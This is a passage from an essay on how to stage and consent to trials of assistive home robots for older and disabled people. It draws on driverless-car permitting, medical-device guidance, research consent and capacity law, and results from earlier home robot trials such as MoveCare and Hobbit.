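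California has treated payment as a separate step since the California Public Utilities Commission's first passenger pilots, which barred companies from taking any money for rides, with or without a driver, according to Streetsblog SF's *California Readying Rules for Automated Vehicle Ride Hailing* (2020). The commission authorised fares later in 2020, but only for companies with a DMV deployment permit. Fares give a company a reason to add rides and to resist scaling back, although they don't make the car more dangerous. A family that pays a monthly fee for a robot on trial may likewise be slower to send it back. US device rules also limit what sponsors can charge participants to the amount needed to recover costs.

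The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) requires companies to have a passenger safety plan for driverless commercial service and to update it when they expand. In August 2026 it approved a wider area for Waymo based on such an update (CPUC, 2026). There is disagreement over how much a company should have to prove again each time it expands. New entrants must attest to 30 days of driving on California's roads before they carry passengers. Los Angeles's transport department wanted companies to repeat this for certain changes, such as a move onto freeways. Waymo replied that the requirement was meant to ensure road experience, which existing operators already had.

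A draft of the California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), published in September, sided with Waymo. The freeway ban two months later shows that experience in one setting is weak evidence about another. Similarly, a robot with 1,000 uneventful home-days in flats has no experience of stairs. The ban does not prove the city right, though, because the DMV has its own mileage requirements for expansion and another 30 days might not have exposed the problem.

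The same draft's approach to airports would suit homes better. For its first airport, an operator of driverless vehicles would have to explain in its safety plan how it will handle the particular risks there. For each later airport, it could either attest that the existing plan covers everything or add what is missing. A robot team could likewise write a full plan for its first home with stairs, then check each later staircase against that plan.

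Britain relies more on the judgement of officials. Companies can already test on its roads without a special permit if a safety driver or remote operator is ready to take control. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created permits for automated passenger services, and the Department for Transport said in 2025 that it would bring forward pilots of driverless taxi-like and bus-like services to spring 2026. A permit specifies the area, the vehicles, any conditions and how long it lasts, up to five years. A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority. The Act sets no minimum mileage and does not make charging fares a separate step, so officials must use permit conditions to create any finer stages.

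### Assistive robots, from simulation to long-term use

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues propose four stages for assistive robots: simulation, laboratory trials, pilots and long-term deployment. In simulation, which exposes nobody to the robot, the team can fill a virtual flat with clutter, dim the lights and measure how quickly the robot recovers after losing track of where it is. They treat good results as necessary for moving to laboratory trials, but not as proof that the robot will be reliable.

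Representative users first meet the robot in a controlled laboratory room. The team checks the emergency stop, the distance the robot keeps from people and its recovery from simple faults, and tries out the consent procedure. The team then pilots the robot in real homes or care homes for weeks or months. It also assesses how well the robot fits the daily routine, how many false alarms it raises, and whether residents can understand and reverse its privacy settings. Long-term deployment adds evidence about breakdowns and maintenance, and lasts long enough for a randomised trial.

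Teams record the same core measures, such as near misses and recovery time, at every stage so that they can compare results. But the proposal does not specify how many successful emergency stops are enough, how many days a pilot needs or who decides whether it may expand. A single threshold would not suit all robots, because a tabletop companion and a machine that lifts people pose different risks. Each team can still set its own thresholds before a stage begins and give the decision to somebody who did not build the robot. Otherwise the engineers will decide what counts as good enough after they have seen the results, probably under pressure from a funding deadline.

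In 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and Ministry of Civil Affairs launched a pilot for elder-care robots, inviting robot makers to work with the organisations that would use their products. Press reports put the minimum for home robots at 200 households for six months. That is about 36,000 home-days, ten times the exposure in the invented trial, and would reveal faults that a university pilot with five families would almost certainly miss.

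These are minimum numbers, but a stage also needs a maximum. A company could meet the requirement by installing 200 robots on the first day, and a serious fault would affect 200 households at once. California's mileage figures are also minimums, but a company has to reach them before it removes the safety driver. The Chinese figures would work well as the final target of a staged trial that began with a handful of homes.

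### What a stage can increase

Teams can expose more people to the system, have them live with it for longer, give it more autonomy, or let it use more physical force. They can also reduce supervision or admit frailer participants. Teams often make several of these changes together, but they can make most of them separately.

A trial can change a system's autonomy and its supervision separately. A Californian test car drives itself from the first stage, and at the next stage nobody sits ready to take over. Similarly, an insulin algorithm can choose the dose in a hospital study while a nurse watches. A team can also limit autonomy and force without changing who is watching. The FDA's 2012 guidance covers both simpler systems that only suspend insulin when glucose is low and systems that adjust the dose continuously. A robot that fetches objects could start by leaving them on a table and only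 later hand them to people, which would bring its arm much closer to the person.

The original plan for the invented trial applies most of its caution to a small part of the exposure. The first two stages account for 240 home-days. The other 3,360, or 93 per cent, fall in stage three, when nobody watches live. That stage also adds sixteen homes and, for the first time, people who live alone. If falls increase, the team will not know whether the cause is the lack of live supervision, a problem in the new homes or the absence of a spouse to move things out of the way.

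The following plan separates these changes. Each home still keeps the robot for 180 days.

| Starts on | Homes in the trial | What changes | Who watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 4 | The robot arrives | A researcher in the room |
| Day 31 | 4 | The researcher leaves | A remote operator, live |
| Day 61 | 4 | Live watching ends | The team reads a nightly record |
| Day 91 | 12 | Eight homes join, where each participant lives with someone | A remote operator for 30 days in the new homes |
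| Day 121 | 20 | Eight people who live alone join | A remote operator for 30 days in the new homes |

The trial now lasts ten months instead of eight. Live remote watching rises from 120 home-days to 600, which would be a serious expense for a university team. In return, the team sees how the robot performs without live supervision in four homes before trying this in twenty, and watches closely when people who live alone first receive the robot.

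Combinations of conditions can still be dangerous even when a trial changes one thing at a time. A robot may be safe with a frail person when somebody is watching, and safe with a fit person when nobody is, yet injure a frail person when nobody is watching. Only the last stage tests that combination, so that stage needs its own gate. On day 151, when the operator is due to stop watching the last eight homes, the team should decide separately for each home whether to stop.

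### Whether frail people should join early or late

The FDA recommends that the first studies of a new artificial pancreas enrol people over 18, who can respond to problems with the device. It also suggests choosing people who have used an insulin pump for more than six months and are willing to test their blood at least four times a day and keep a log. Children should generally join only after enough adults have used the system and the results show that it poses no significant risk and could benefit children. A home robot trial that followed this approach would start with fit, alert adults and enrol people with dementia last.

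Trials start with competent adults because nobody knows at first how often a new system fails, and a person who can notice a fault and step away is less likely to be hurt by it. Competent adults can also describe what went wrong, which helps engineers fix it before frailer people are exposed to the system.

An objection to starting with fit, alert adults is that the machine may end up suited mainly to them. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues report that recordings of older voices and atypical speech are scarce, and that the available videos of falls are often staged and show a limited range of people. A robot may therefore enter its first home trained on little data from the people it is for. If those people join the trials last, the team will discover late that the robot cannot understand them, as happened with the therapy prototype whose speech recognition often failed for people with dementia.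 By then the design may be too expensive to change, and a major change would undermine the evidence from the earlier stages.

Results from able users can also make a system look safer than it is, because they correct some of its mistakes. Suppose a robot leaves an object in the way once a month. A fit adult notices it nine times in ten, while someone with poor sight and dementia notices it one time in ten. The robot makes the mistake equally often for both, but the second person misses the object nine times as often. A gate that counts only injuries would let the trial advance on the first person's results, so it should also count near misses.

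The FDA's guidance partly protects against this problem. Under it, the group a sponsor studies can affect which uses are approved, and the pivotal study should involve the people who will use the device. A company selling a robot as a household convenience faces no such check, so it could test the robot on fit 65-year-olds and then sell it to frail 90-year-olds.

The FDA's reason for starting with able adults is also weaker when supervision is close. In a hospital, the medical team can respond to a fault, so the patient does not have to do it alone. The patient's ability matters most at home, late in the sequence. This suggests admitting some frail people early, while somebody else can respond for them.

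How well supervision protects participants depends on how fast the harm happens. An insulin error usually develops slowly enough for a nurse to notice and intervene. A robot can knock a walking frame in less than a second, before the researcher reaches the stop button. Supervision can make up for a participant's slow reactions when the robot misunderstands speech, gives confusing reminders or forgets a delivery, but it can do little about a sudden collision.

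In the invented trial, people with dementia should therefore help test the robot's voice and reminders from the laboratory stage onwards. One or two could be among the first four participants if they are steady on their feet, because all four live with someone and have a researcher present. The nine people who use walking frames should join after the team has tested collisions on dummies and shown that a fixed sensor stops the robot in time. Before then, they can try the robot's controls while its wheels and arm are switched off.

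A few early participants will reveal only common problems. If the robot fails to understand half of all people with dementia, testing it with two of them gives a 75 per cent chance of revealing the problem. If it fails with one in ten, the chance is only 19 per cent. Early inclusion therefore cannot replace a later, larger study with the intended users.

Research ethics has moved some way towards this position. The 2024 Declaration of Helsinki allows researchers to include people in situations of particular vulnerability if the research could not be done with a less vulnerable group, or if leaving them out would perpetuate or worsen the disparities they face. Similarly, under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, officials deciding whether to grant a permit must consider whether the service is likely to improve understanding of how to design such services for older and disabled passengers. A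 company can therefore strengthen its application by planning for these passengers during the pilot rather than after the service is finished.

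## Consent when capacity varies and the system changes

Admitting frail people to a trial early is fair only if they consent, and in a home trial that consent can become outdated. By the fourth month, the participant's memory may be worse, the robot may have had three updates, and a daughter who hasn't signed a consent form may have moved in.

### What makes consent valid

Consent is valid when a person with capacity knows what the research involves, understands it and agrees freely before it starts. *Informed Consent FAQs*, from the US health department (HHS), treats telling people the facts, helping them understand and keeping the choice voluntary as separate tasks. Each can fail on its own. For example, a person may understand everything about a robot but feel unable to refuse the nurse who suggested it, or may feel free to refuse but not have grasped that the robot has cameras.

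Under the Common Rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019), researchers must begin with a short summary of the reasons someone might or might not want to join. They must then explain the study's purpose, length and procedures, the foreseeable risks and likely benefits, any alternatives, how confidential records will be, and whom to contact. If the risk is more than minimal, they must say whether an injured participant would get treatment or compensation. They cannot ask people to waive legal rights or release the sponsor from liability for negligence, which rules out many standard terms of service. The FDA's rule for device trials, in the eCFR's *Informed Consent of Human Subjects*, likewise requires researchers to give people enough opportunity to consider whether to join.

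Researchers have to add some items to the consent information only when appropriate, including a warning about risks that are not yet foreseeable, the consequences of withdrawing, and a promise to pass on new findings that might change a participant's mind. In a trial of a robot that learns, all three are appropriate from the first day.

### Consent and withdrawal under the EU AI Act

Article 61 of the EU AI Act sets the consent rules for real-world testing under Article 60. Before the test, the company must give the person concise, clear, relevant and understandable information on five points, and then obtain their freely given consent.

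| What the company must explain | For the fetching robot |
|---|---|
| The nature and objectives of the test, and any inconvenience | What the maker wants to find out, and that the robot may block the hallway |
| The conditions of the test, including how long the person will take part | Which rooms, who watches and when, and the 180 days |
| The person's rights, in particular to refuse, or to withdraw at any time, without detriment and without giving a reason | That a phone call is enough to end it |
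| How to ask for the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions to be reversed or disregarded | Whom to ring if the robot keeps leaving water on the low stool |
| The test's EU-wide identification number, and contact details for the company or its legal representative | A card on the fridge |

The company must date and document the consent and give a copy to the participant or their legal representative.

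The list includes inconvenience but not the risk of injury, which US researchers have to describe. A company could tell a woman with brittle bones that the robot may be inconvenient, omit that it could knock her over, and still cover all five points. An ethics committee or an attentive authority should insist that the company disclose the risk of injury.

The AI Act is also unclear about people who cannot consent for themselves. Article 61 requires consent from "the subjects of testing". A representative may receive a copy of the documented consent and, under Article 60, may withdraw the participant, but neither article specifies whether a representative can enrol anyone. On a strict reading, a daughter who represents her father could withdraw him from a test but could not enrol him in it. National law has to settle the question.

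A participant who withdraws can also request the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 141*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes deletion as following withdrawal, without mentioning a request. It also treats consent to the test as separate from consent to data processing under privacy law. A company should therefore seek both consents at the start and delete a participant's data by default when they withdraw, since someone with dementia who wants a robot removed is unlikely to make a separate request about its recordings.

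Under the Act, withdrawing consent does not affect "the activities already carried out". If the maker has already trained an update on a participant's recordings, it is unclear from the Act whether deletion also covers the trained model. European data protection authorities judge case by case whether such a model still contains personal data. To be honest with participants, a consent form would need to explain this before recording begins.

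Deletion can also make a robot look safer than it is. Suppose twenty homes have ten near misses, six of them in four homes that later withdraw. If the team deletes all data from those four homes, four near misses remain across sixteen homes, and the rate falls from 0.5 to 0.25 per home. Under FDA policy, sponsors keep the data they collected before a participant withdrew, because removing them could bias the results. Keeping an anonymous count of near misses for each software version would preserve most of the safety evidence and still respect the European right, although true anonymity is difficult with only twenty households.

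### How researchers assess capacity

In England and Wales, researchers must presume that an adult has capacity, and an unwise choice does not prove otherwise. The Health Research Authority's guidance, *Mental Capacity Act* (2026), sets out a two-step test. The researcher asks whether the person has an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain and, if so, whether it leaves them unable to make this particular decision. A person is unable to decide if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice by any means.

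English law accepts a decision from someone who can retain the relevant information only briefly. A woman with dementia may therefore give valid consent to a robot trial in the morning and not recognise the robot in her kitchen that evening. Her consent still counts, but somebody has to explain the robot to her again, perhaps every day, and notice how she reacts.

The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR) is a structured interview for judging capacity that covers understanding, appreciation (seeing how the facts apply to oneself), reasoning and expressing a choice. According to *Promoting successful participation of people living with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias*, it takes about 20 minutes and has no pass mark, so the interviewer still has to decide whether the person has capacity.

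Researchers must also rewrite the MacCAT-CR's questions for each study. Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh needed two rounds of an expert survey to agree on the key facts about two Alzheimer's drugs (*Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR*, 2025). Nobody appears to have done the same for home robots. A team could start by asking what the cameras record, whether anyone is watching at night and what an update might change.

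Judging capacity by diagnosis alone is worse. Karneboge and colleagues report that people tend to underestimate capacity in Alzheimer's patients and overestimate it in mild cognitive impairment, where studies have found up to a fifth of people unable to consent. *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*, which used the version of the interview for treatment decisions, found that patients scored lower than healthy people on understanding but not significantly lower on the other three abilities. This is mildly encouraging for robot trials, because a team can demonstrate a robot in the person's living room, and a demonstration is easier to follow than a description of an infusion.

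The University of California, San Diego Brief Assessment of Capacity to Consent (UBACC) has ten questions, each worth up to two points, and takes less than five minutes. In *Application of a Decisional Capacity Assessment for Older Research Participants*, Xu, Fields and colleagues (2023) used it by telephone with about 130 people aged 65 to 93 who had cognitive impairment and received home-delivered meals. They were recruiting for a telephone-based social programme and accepted people who scored at least 14.5.

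Nearly all participants knew that they would be paid (98.5 per cent) and that they did not have to join (96.2 per cent). But 87.7 per cent gave the wrong answer when asked whether the study might bring them no benefit, and some insisted that it would help them even after the researchers explained again. Nearly half could not describe a risk or discomfort, and the most common wrong answer was that they faced none. Some of this optimism was reasonable, because the programme was low-risk and participants had first heard of it from case managers they trusted, but it would be much less reasonable in a trial of a robot with an arm.

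A total score can hide these gaps. Someone who scores nothing on the questions about risk and lack of benefit can still get 16 out of 20 and pass. Answers to the ten questions were also only weakly related to each other in this group, with an internal consistency of 0.30, compared with about 0.75 in earlier studies. A robot team that uses the UBACC should therefore require a correct answer on risk whatever the total score, and give a longer interview to anyone who scores near the pass mark.

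Under English rules, the researcher is responsible for deciding whether a person has capacity, consulting care professionals as appropriate. This creates a conflict of interest when the team is short of participants. In the United States, *Adults Who Lack Capacity to Consent to Research*, the National Institutes of Health's guidance for its own studies, requires the study plan to state who will assess capacity, by what method and whether they will repeat the assessment. For the fetching robot, somebody outside the team should reassess the six participants with dementia before each new stage, and sooner if a carer reports a change.

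### Who decides when a participant cannot

Xu and colleagues turned away people who scored below the cut-off. Excluding everyone who cannot consent is simple, but the 2024 Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to weigh the harms of exclusion against those of inclusion. Lindholm and colleagues explain that recent research ethics also treats vulnerability as more than a problem with consent, since the research itself can make people vulnerable. For example, a participant with full capacity who has consented is still vulnerable if the team puts a robot with weak brakes in her hallway.

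The law on including people who cannot consent varies widely. The European column below summarises Article 64 of the Medical Devices Regulation, which applies only if the robot is a medical device.

| | United States | England and Wales | EU device trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A legally authorised representative consents | The researcher decides after consulting someone close to the person, whose advice against joining is binding | A legally designated representative consents |
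| Main limits | The ethics committee must ensure additional safeguards | The research must concern an impairing condition, and a study of people with capacity could not do as well | The trial must concern the participant's own condition and promise a direct benefit that outweighs the risks |
| If the person refuses | Federal rules have no specific procedure for adults with impaired capacity; NIH requires their agreement where possible | Signs of resistance count, and any indication of wanting to leave normally ends participation | The team must respect an explicit refusal from someone able to form an opinion and assess the information |

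Under US federal rules, state law determines who can be a representative, and HHS notes that most states have no law specifically on consent to research. State law on medical treatment may help if the research involves that treatment, but it is unlikely to cover a robot that fetches spectacles. In most states it is therefore unclear whether a wife can legally enrol her husband. A presentation on NIH's bioethics site lists California, New Jersey and Virginia as exceptions with modern laws. A federal advisory committee described the wider situation as a "legal and regulatory void" in a report published by HHS (2009).

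The health department has since added a fallback to its definition of a representative, which the University of Utah IRB's *Ethical Considerations for Surrogate Consent* (2025) gives beside the FDA's. Where no law applies, researchers under the department's rules can turn to whoever their institution's policy accepts for ordinary care decisions. This gives university teams a usable answer, although the policy it relies on was written for hospital treatment.

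It is better to ask participants early who should represent them. HHS suggests that people whose capacity may decline consider choosing a representative while they still have capacity. That person can then step in without the participant's children arguing over who is in charge. If a participant can no longer choose and has no guardian or appointed proxy, NIH lists the spouse or partner first, then adult children.

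Under English law, nobody can consent to research on behalf of another adult, except in certain drug trials that have their own rules. The researcher instead asks a consultee, who is an unpaid carer or someone else interested in the person's welfare, what the person would have wanted. This question helps separate the person's wishes from the consultee's own. For example, a tired wife may want the trial because the robot gives her two free afternoons a week, but that isn't evidence that her husband would have wanted it. The researcher can nominate a paid carer as consultee only if nobody else is available and the carer has no connection to the project.

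The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* also allows a robot trial to include people who lack capacity only if the research is connected with a condition that impairs the mind or brain, or with its treatment. A study of how people with dementia use a robot that fetches objects would probably qualify, but a study of whether a robot helps people who cannot bend probably would not, even if some of them also had dementia. If the trial has no potential to benefit the participant, the risk must be negligible and the research must not interfere significantly with their privacy. Keeping cameras in someone's living room for six months would probably be a significant interference.

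University ethics committees in England and Wales cannot approve research involving people who lack capacity to consent, so an engineering department has to apply to a recognised committee, such as those of the National Health Service. A team may discover this only months into a trial, when a participant loses capacity, because consent generally lapses at that point. The researchers must then either withdraw the participant and destroy or anonymise the data, or obtain approval and consult somebody about whether the participant should continue. EU device law seems more permissive. The conditions in Article 64 are worded for people who had not given consent, or had not refused it, before they lost capacity, so earlier consent may still count. NIH requires a representative's consent if the loss of capacity is permanent, but not if it is temporary.

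### What counts as refusal

A person who can no longer weigh the risks of a trial can still dislike it. With a home robot, they may show this by covering the camera with a towel, unplugging the robot, or leaving the kitchen whenever it comes in. The Mental Capacity Act covers such behaviour because it forbids researchers from doing anything to which the participant appears to object, whether by "showing signs of resistance or otherwise". EU device law protects an explicit wish to refuse from someone who can assess the information, so it might not cover these actions.

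The English rule has an exception for actions meant to protect the person from harm or to reduce pain or discomfort. A robot maker could say that about almost every reminder to drink, sit down or take a walking frame, which could leave the rule with little effect. The safer reading is that the exception covers a particular act, such as stopping someone from walking into the robot, and does not justify keeping the robot in the house. A separate duty supports this reading. If the person indicates in any way that they want to leave the project, the researcher must withdraw them without delay. Only treatment may continue, and only if stopping it would seriously endanger their health.

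The man may cover the camera because he is refusing the robot, or because he is cold or annoyed with his son. The team should agree with the household beforehand which behaviour will count as a refusal, pause the robot when it occurs and see whether he is more at ease without it. Pausing a robot for a day does little harm compared with overriding somebody who has no other way to object.

### Supported decision-making

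Many disability advocates object to having anyone decide for another adult. They draw on the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In 2014 the committee that monitors the treaty called on governments to replace substitute decision-making with support for people to make their own decisions. It also rejected tests of mental ability as grounds for taking away a person's legal right to decide. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee said, others should follow the best interpretation of that person's will and preferences rather than judge what is in their best interests.

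In a robot trial, support could mean inviting a trusted friend to the consent meeting, asking one question at a time, showing pictures of what the camera sees, and letting the participant try the robot for a weekend before deciding whether to keep it for six months. The participant still decides. English law already requires much of this, since researchers must help people make their own decisions as far as practicable.

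The two sides therefore disagree mostly about what should happen when support is not enough. The convention forbids scientific experiments on anyone without their free consent. If only the person's own consent counts, a trial cannot include someone with advanced dementia who has no way to express a view, which is the kind of exclusion the Declaration of Helsinki warns about. If a supporter may interpret the person's wishes, that person can take part, but the supporter then has much the same role as an English consultee.

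Support, like substitute consent, is also vulnerable to the helper's own interests. A son who describes the robot warmly and the cameras briefly can obtain his mother's signature without deciding for her. Substitute consent at least records who made the decision. A sensible trial would use support for everyone, have somebody independent sit in on the conversation, and seek a representative or consultee only for decisions the participant cannot make even with support. A participant may well be able to decide whether the robot enters the bedroom long after they can no longer weigh up the trial as a whole.

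### Agreeing to something that changes

A participant in New Hampshire asked for a shoe reminder himself but later found it intrusive. According to Sanborn, Jing Wang, a nursing researcher who studies the project's ethics, said the reminder had begun to affect his sense of independence. He felt he could manage his shoes without a prompt.

Nothing suggests that the software was at fault. The man learned what he had agreed to by living with it, and he could not have learned this from a consent form. He should not have to leave the trial to get rid of one reminder, so a team should ask for consent to each main function separately and let people cancel them one by one. The case is harder if he was wrong about his shoes, and the illness that made the reminder useful also made it seem unnecessary. If he has the capacity to decide about reminders, the decision is still his, and the team can look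 for a less irritating way to prevent a fall.

HHS's guidance offers a workable test for changes to the robot itself. An ethics committee should consider whether a change could affect participants' understanding of the study or their willingness to continue. The guidance also recommends reaffirming consent periodically in long or complex studies, even without significant changes. It was written for ordinary research, so the following is one way to apply it to the fetching robot.

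| Change | What the team should do |
|---|---|
| A bug fix that nobody in the home would notice | Record it |
| A new voice or a different time for reminders | Tell the household, and change it back on request |
| A new sensor, a new recipient for recordings, or training on data that the participant thought would stay in the home | Ask for fresh consent |
| The robot begins handing objects to people after leaving them on a table | Demonstrate it, then ask for fresh consent |
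| Live supervision ends | Ask again, unless the participant agreed to this step at the start and still understands it |
| A near miss in another home reveals a new risk | Tell every household promptly and ask whether they want to continue |

Asking for consent to every update would make consent less meaningful. Monthly updates over six months in twenty homes would require 120 consent conversations, and by the third update most people would sign without listening. The team can instead ask at the start for consent to a defined range of changes, much as the FDA can review planned modifications together with a device. Unlike "It will improve over time," theStatement "It will learn where you keep things, and it will always stop half a metre away" is a promise that a participant can understand and an engineer can check.

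Learning inside one home is harder to handle because there is no new version to prompt a conversation with the participant. The robot may come a centimetre closer each day, and the participant may not notice. Researchers could visit monthly to show the participant what the robot has learned and undo anything unwelcome.

Some participants will be unable to give fresh consent when the system changes. If a woman agreed to the robot in January and lost capacity in March, someone else would have to decide whether to accept an April update that adds a microphone. The team should therefore be able to leave the new function off in one home while turning it on in the others. Otherwise it must either withdraw her from the trial or change the terms she agreed to because she can no longer object.

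### Spouses, carers and visitors

A robot in a shared home records everyone who lives there and can collide with any of them. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues observe that consent in care settings is rarely a one-time event, partly because staff rotate and relatives visit. They recommend lights that show when the robot is recording, a one-touch pause, short retention periods, and obscuring faces and voices in any data that leave the device.

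Research law may already treat some of these people as participants. Under the Common Rule, a person becomes a research subject when an investigator obtains identifiable private information about them for a study, even if nobody thinks of them as enrolled. A husband whose conversations the researchers analyse could easily meet that definition. The AI Act defines a subject as somebody who participates in the test. That probably excludes a neighbour whom the camera records in passing, though data protection law still covers her.

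How thorough the consent process is should depend on how much contact a person has with the robot. A spouse who lives with it for 180 days faces most of the same risks as the participant and should have their own consent form and the right to refuse. This lets the spouse veto a trial the participant may badly want, but overriding the spouse would mean recording someone in their own bedroom against their will. Visitors need a sign at the door and someone willing to switch the camera off.

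A paid carer who dislikes being filmed can ask for the robot to be paused, but she may fear losing the shift. HHS warns that employees may worry about how refusing research will affect their jobs, even if the worry is mistaken. A firm rule that the camera stays off during personal care would protect her and the participant without her having to ask.

Notices do little to address physical risk. An 85-year-old friend who comes for tea does not accept the risk of a fall by walking past a sign, and her host cannot accept it for her. So the fixed stop has to work for people the robot has not encountered before.

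### When leaving is costly

The right to withdraw without detriment protects a household less once it has arranged its life around the robot. Brenda Marquis stopped relying on grocery deliveries when she felt able to leave Brian with the robot. If the couple left the trial over a new feature, nobody would penalise them, but she could lose her afternoons out, which no version of the right to withdraw would restore.

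Families can feel pressure to join a trial even before it begins. Sanborn reports that home care for the families the New Hampshire team studied costs nearly 6,000 dollars a month on average. HHS recognises that access to services can unduly influence a decision to join research, and a free robot could be the only daily help a family can get. Such families have the most to gain, so they shouldn't be turned away for this reason, but researchers should tell them what other help exists and help them apply for it whether or not they join.

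Money can also keep people in a trial they want to leave. For this reason, HHS recommends spreading payments over a long study, for example monthly in a six-month trial, rather than making a single payment at the end. Participants may also stay out of affection. A lonely man may look forward to seeing the graduate student who comes every Thursday to fix the robot, and he would lose those visits if he sent the robot back. He should be able to tell somebody outside the team that he wants to stop, and the student could reasonably visit once more afterwards.

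It is best to plan a household's exit from the trial before the robot arrives, while the household still remembers how it managed without one. The team can record those arrangements, keep them available where possible, and schedule a few days without the robot each month. If the household can no longer manage on those days, it has become dependent on the robot, and the team should learn this long before the trial ends and its post-trial obligations begin.

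### Whether public permission can replace consent

Passengers in California's self-driving car pilots consent to the ride, but the state permits the test on behalf of pedestrians. This is defensible because no company could get consent from everyone who might cross the road, and if it had to, a single refusal would stop the test across the whole city. Elected governments already decide who may drive near pedestrians, including learners, and their regulators can restrict a service later if it proves dangerous.

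But a permit does not give her any choice, and the risk may not fall evenly. A person with a walking frame takes longer to cross the road, and so may face more risk than the official who approved the route. Public permission is most convincing when it is impractical to ask individuals, the added risk to each is small, and someone accountable looks out for those who face more of it.

US research law has a similar test for waiving consent, although vehicle pilots do not normally go through it. An ethics committee may waive consent if the research involves no more than minimal risk, could not practicably proceed without the waiver, and would not harm participants' rights or welfare, among other conditions. A road test clearly meets the practicability condition. The company is running the test partly to find out whether the risk is minimal, which is a good argument for starting with a safety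 driver.

A home trial fails the same test because researchers can ask for consent in person. The Common Rule has a separate waiver for research on public benefit or service programmes that state or local officials run or approve, and this waiver does not require the research to be minimal risk. A county that tested robots through its home-care service might try to use it, but the county would still have to show that it could not practicably do the research if it had to obtain consent. That would be difficult when its staff already visit every client.

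Individual consent has its own limits, since a participant cannot inspect the braking software and may eagerly join a badly designed trial that public review would be able to stop. Trials of home robots therefore need both consent and review. Visitors to the home need the review most because, like the pedestrian, they will never see a consent form. An ethics committee or public authority has to decide how much risk the robot may pose to them before it enters the house.

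## What trials with older and disabled people have found

Most trials of robots in people's homes have been small, and most were designed to test whether people would live with a robot, not how often it would hurt them. The reports still contain a good deal of information about what goes wrong, often mentioned only in passing.

Hobbit, an EU-funded project, placed a one-armed robot about 125 centimetres tall with older people living alone in Sweden, Austria and Greece, for three weeks each. The robot drove itself around, checked on the user every three hours, telephoned relatives if it could not find her, and could sometimes pick things up from the floor. Eighteen people had the robot, but the team analysed only 16 because data were missing for two, so some accounts of the project give 18 users and others 16 households. *Implications of Doing Research on Socially Assistive Robots in Real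 Homes* (Frennert, Eftring and Östlund, 2017) describes the Swedish homes in more detail. Its seven participants, all women aged between 76 and 90, are among the 18.

A later EU project, MoveCare, left its robots in place for much longer. *User feedback and remote supervision for assisted living with mobile robots* (Luperto, Romeo and colleagues, 2022) reports 132 robot-weeks in ten flats in Milan and in Badajoz, Spain, with at least ten weeks in each flat. The robot was a wheeled machine with a face on a screen. A few times a day it left its dock, searched the flat for the person, and gave a reminder, asked a question or asked them to step on a scale. *Integrating Social Assistive Robots, IoT, Virtual Communities and Smart Objects* (Luperto, Monroy and colleagues, 2022) covers the wider campaign, which collected more than 300 weeks of data. Not all of that was robot time, because only half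 of the users had a robot and the others had only the sensors and the tablet activities.

Two trials used stationary robots. In *A Social Robot in Home Care*, Zhao, Leung and colleagues (2025) gave 30 people in Hong Kong, aged 51 to 88, a talking robot called KaKa for six weeks. KaKa is 30 centimetres tall and can turn its head but cannot move around, which the team considered safer in small flats. In the other trial, nine people with dementia spent a week with Co-STAR, a therapy robot that sits in a box on a table.

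The New Hampshire robot does move around. Its pilots are the longest with people who have dementia, at about six months for each of five families, and the team had finished one by November 2025. For physical disability, the most detailed recent evidence comes from *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026), in which one man with quadriplegia controlled a Stretch robot at home for 12 days using signals from his paralysed muscles.

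| Trial | People and time | Autonomy, and who could step in | What went wrong | What the accounts say about harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbit, including Frennert and colleagues | 18 older people, 3 weeks each | Drove itself; the team came to fix it | Unreliable pick-up, lost position | The robot ran into furniture and walls |
| MoveCare robot homes, Luperto and colleagues | 14 older people, 10 of them analysed, at least 10 weeks each | Drove itself; remote technicians | 177 failed tasks, 455 losses of position | No collisions with users and no damage |
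| KaKa, Zhao and colleagues | 30 adults, 6 weeks each | Talked but did not travel; helpline and home visits | Misunderstood speech; use fell in the largest group | Safety tests before the trial, which then measured acceptability |
| Co-STAR, Akinrintoyo and Salomons | 9 people with dementia, 1 week each | Ran sessions itself; carers often helped | 37 missed sessions | No count of adverse events |
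| New Hampshire, Sanborn | 5 families, about 6 months each | Drove itself; graduate students maintained it | New technical problems with each participant | No harms mentioned |
| Muscle control, Yang and colleagues | 1 man with quadriplegia, 12 days | He steered, with some automatic help; a researcher stayed nearby | Signals shifted, so the team retrained the software about twice a day | The arm touched his torso without injuring him |

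### How often the robots failed

In the MoveCare project's laboratory tests, navigation, docking and speech recognition each succeeded well over 90 per cent of the time. The engineers then ran a robot in one cluttered flat for nine days and gave it about a month's worth of work. Somebody had to rescue it at the end of only three of its 116 tasks. However, it failed to dock 22 times, because it had often parked close to the user to talk and then had trouble getting out. Gaps narrower than 70 centimetres also slowed it down. The engineers had seen the problem with narrow gaps in the laboratory but had badly underestimated how often it would occur in a home.

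Luperto and colleagues fixed what they could and moved on to the real flats, where the system requested 1,539 reminders, questions and weigh-ins. The robots completed 1,130 of these and failed at 177. The other 232 never took place, for instance because the internet was down or the person had gone out. The researchers report a success rate of 86 per cent, which excludes these 232. They count a cancelled task as a good outcome because the robot had recognised that conditions were wrong and the system could try again another day. That seems fair for a quiz question, but a person needs a reminder to take heart tablets the same day. For such reminders, the figure that matters is the share of all requested tasks that were completed, which was 73 per cent.

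The robots also lost track of their position 455 times in just under 14 kilometres of driving, about once every 30 metres, or every second day in each home. Most of the time the robot could not recover alone and had to ask the user for help, which could mean moving a chair or pushing the robot back to its dock. This was usually a nuisance, because the participants were 75 on average and the trial excluded anyone with cognitive impairment. For someone who uses a walking frame, giving that help would add a risk of falling.

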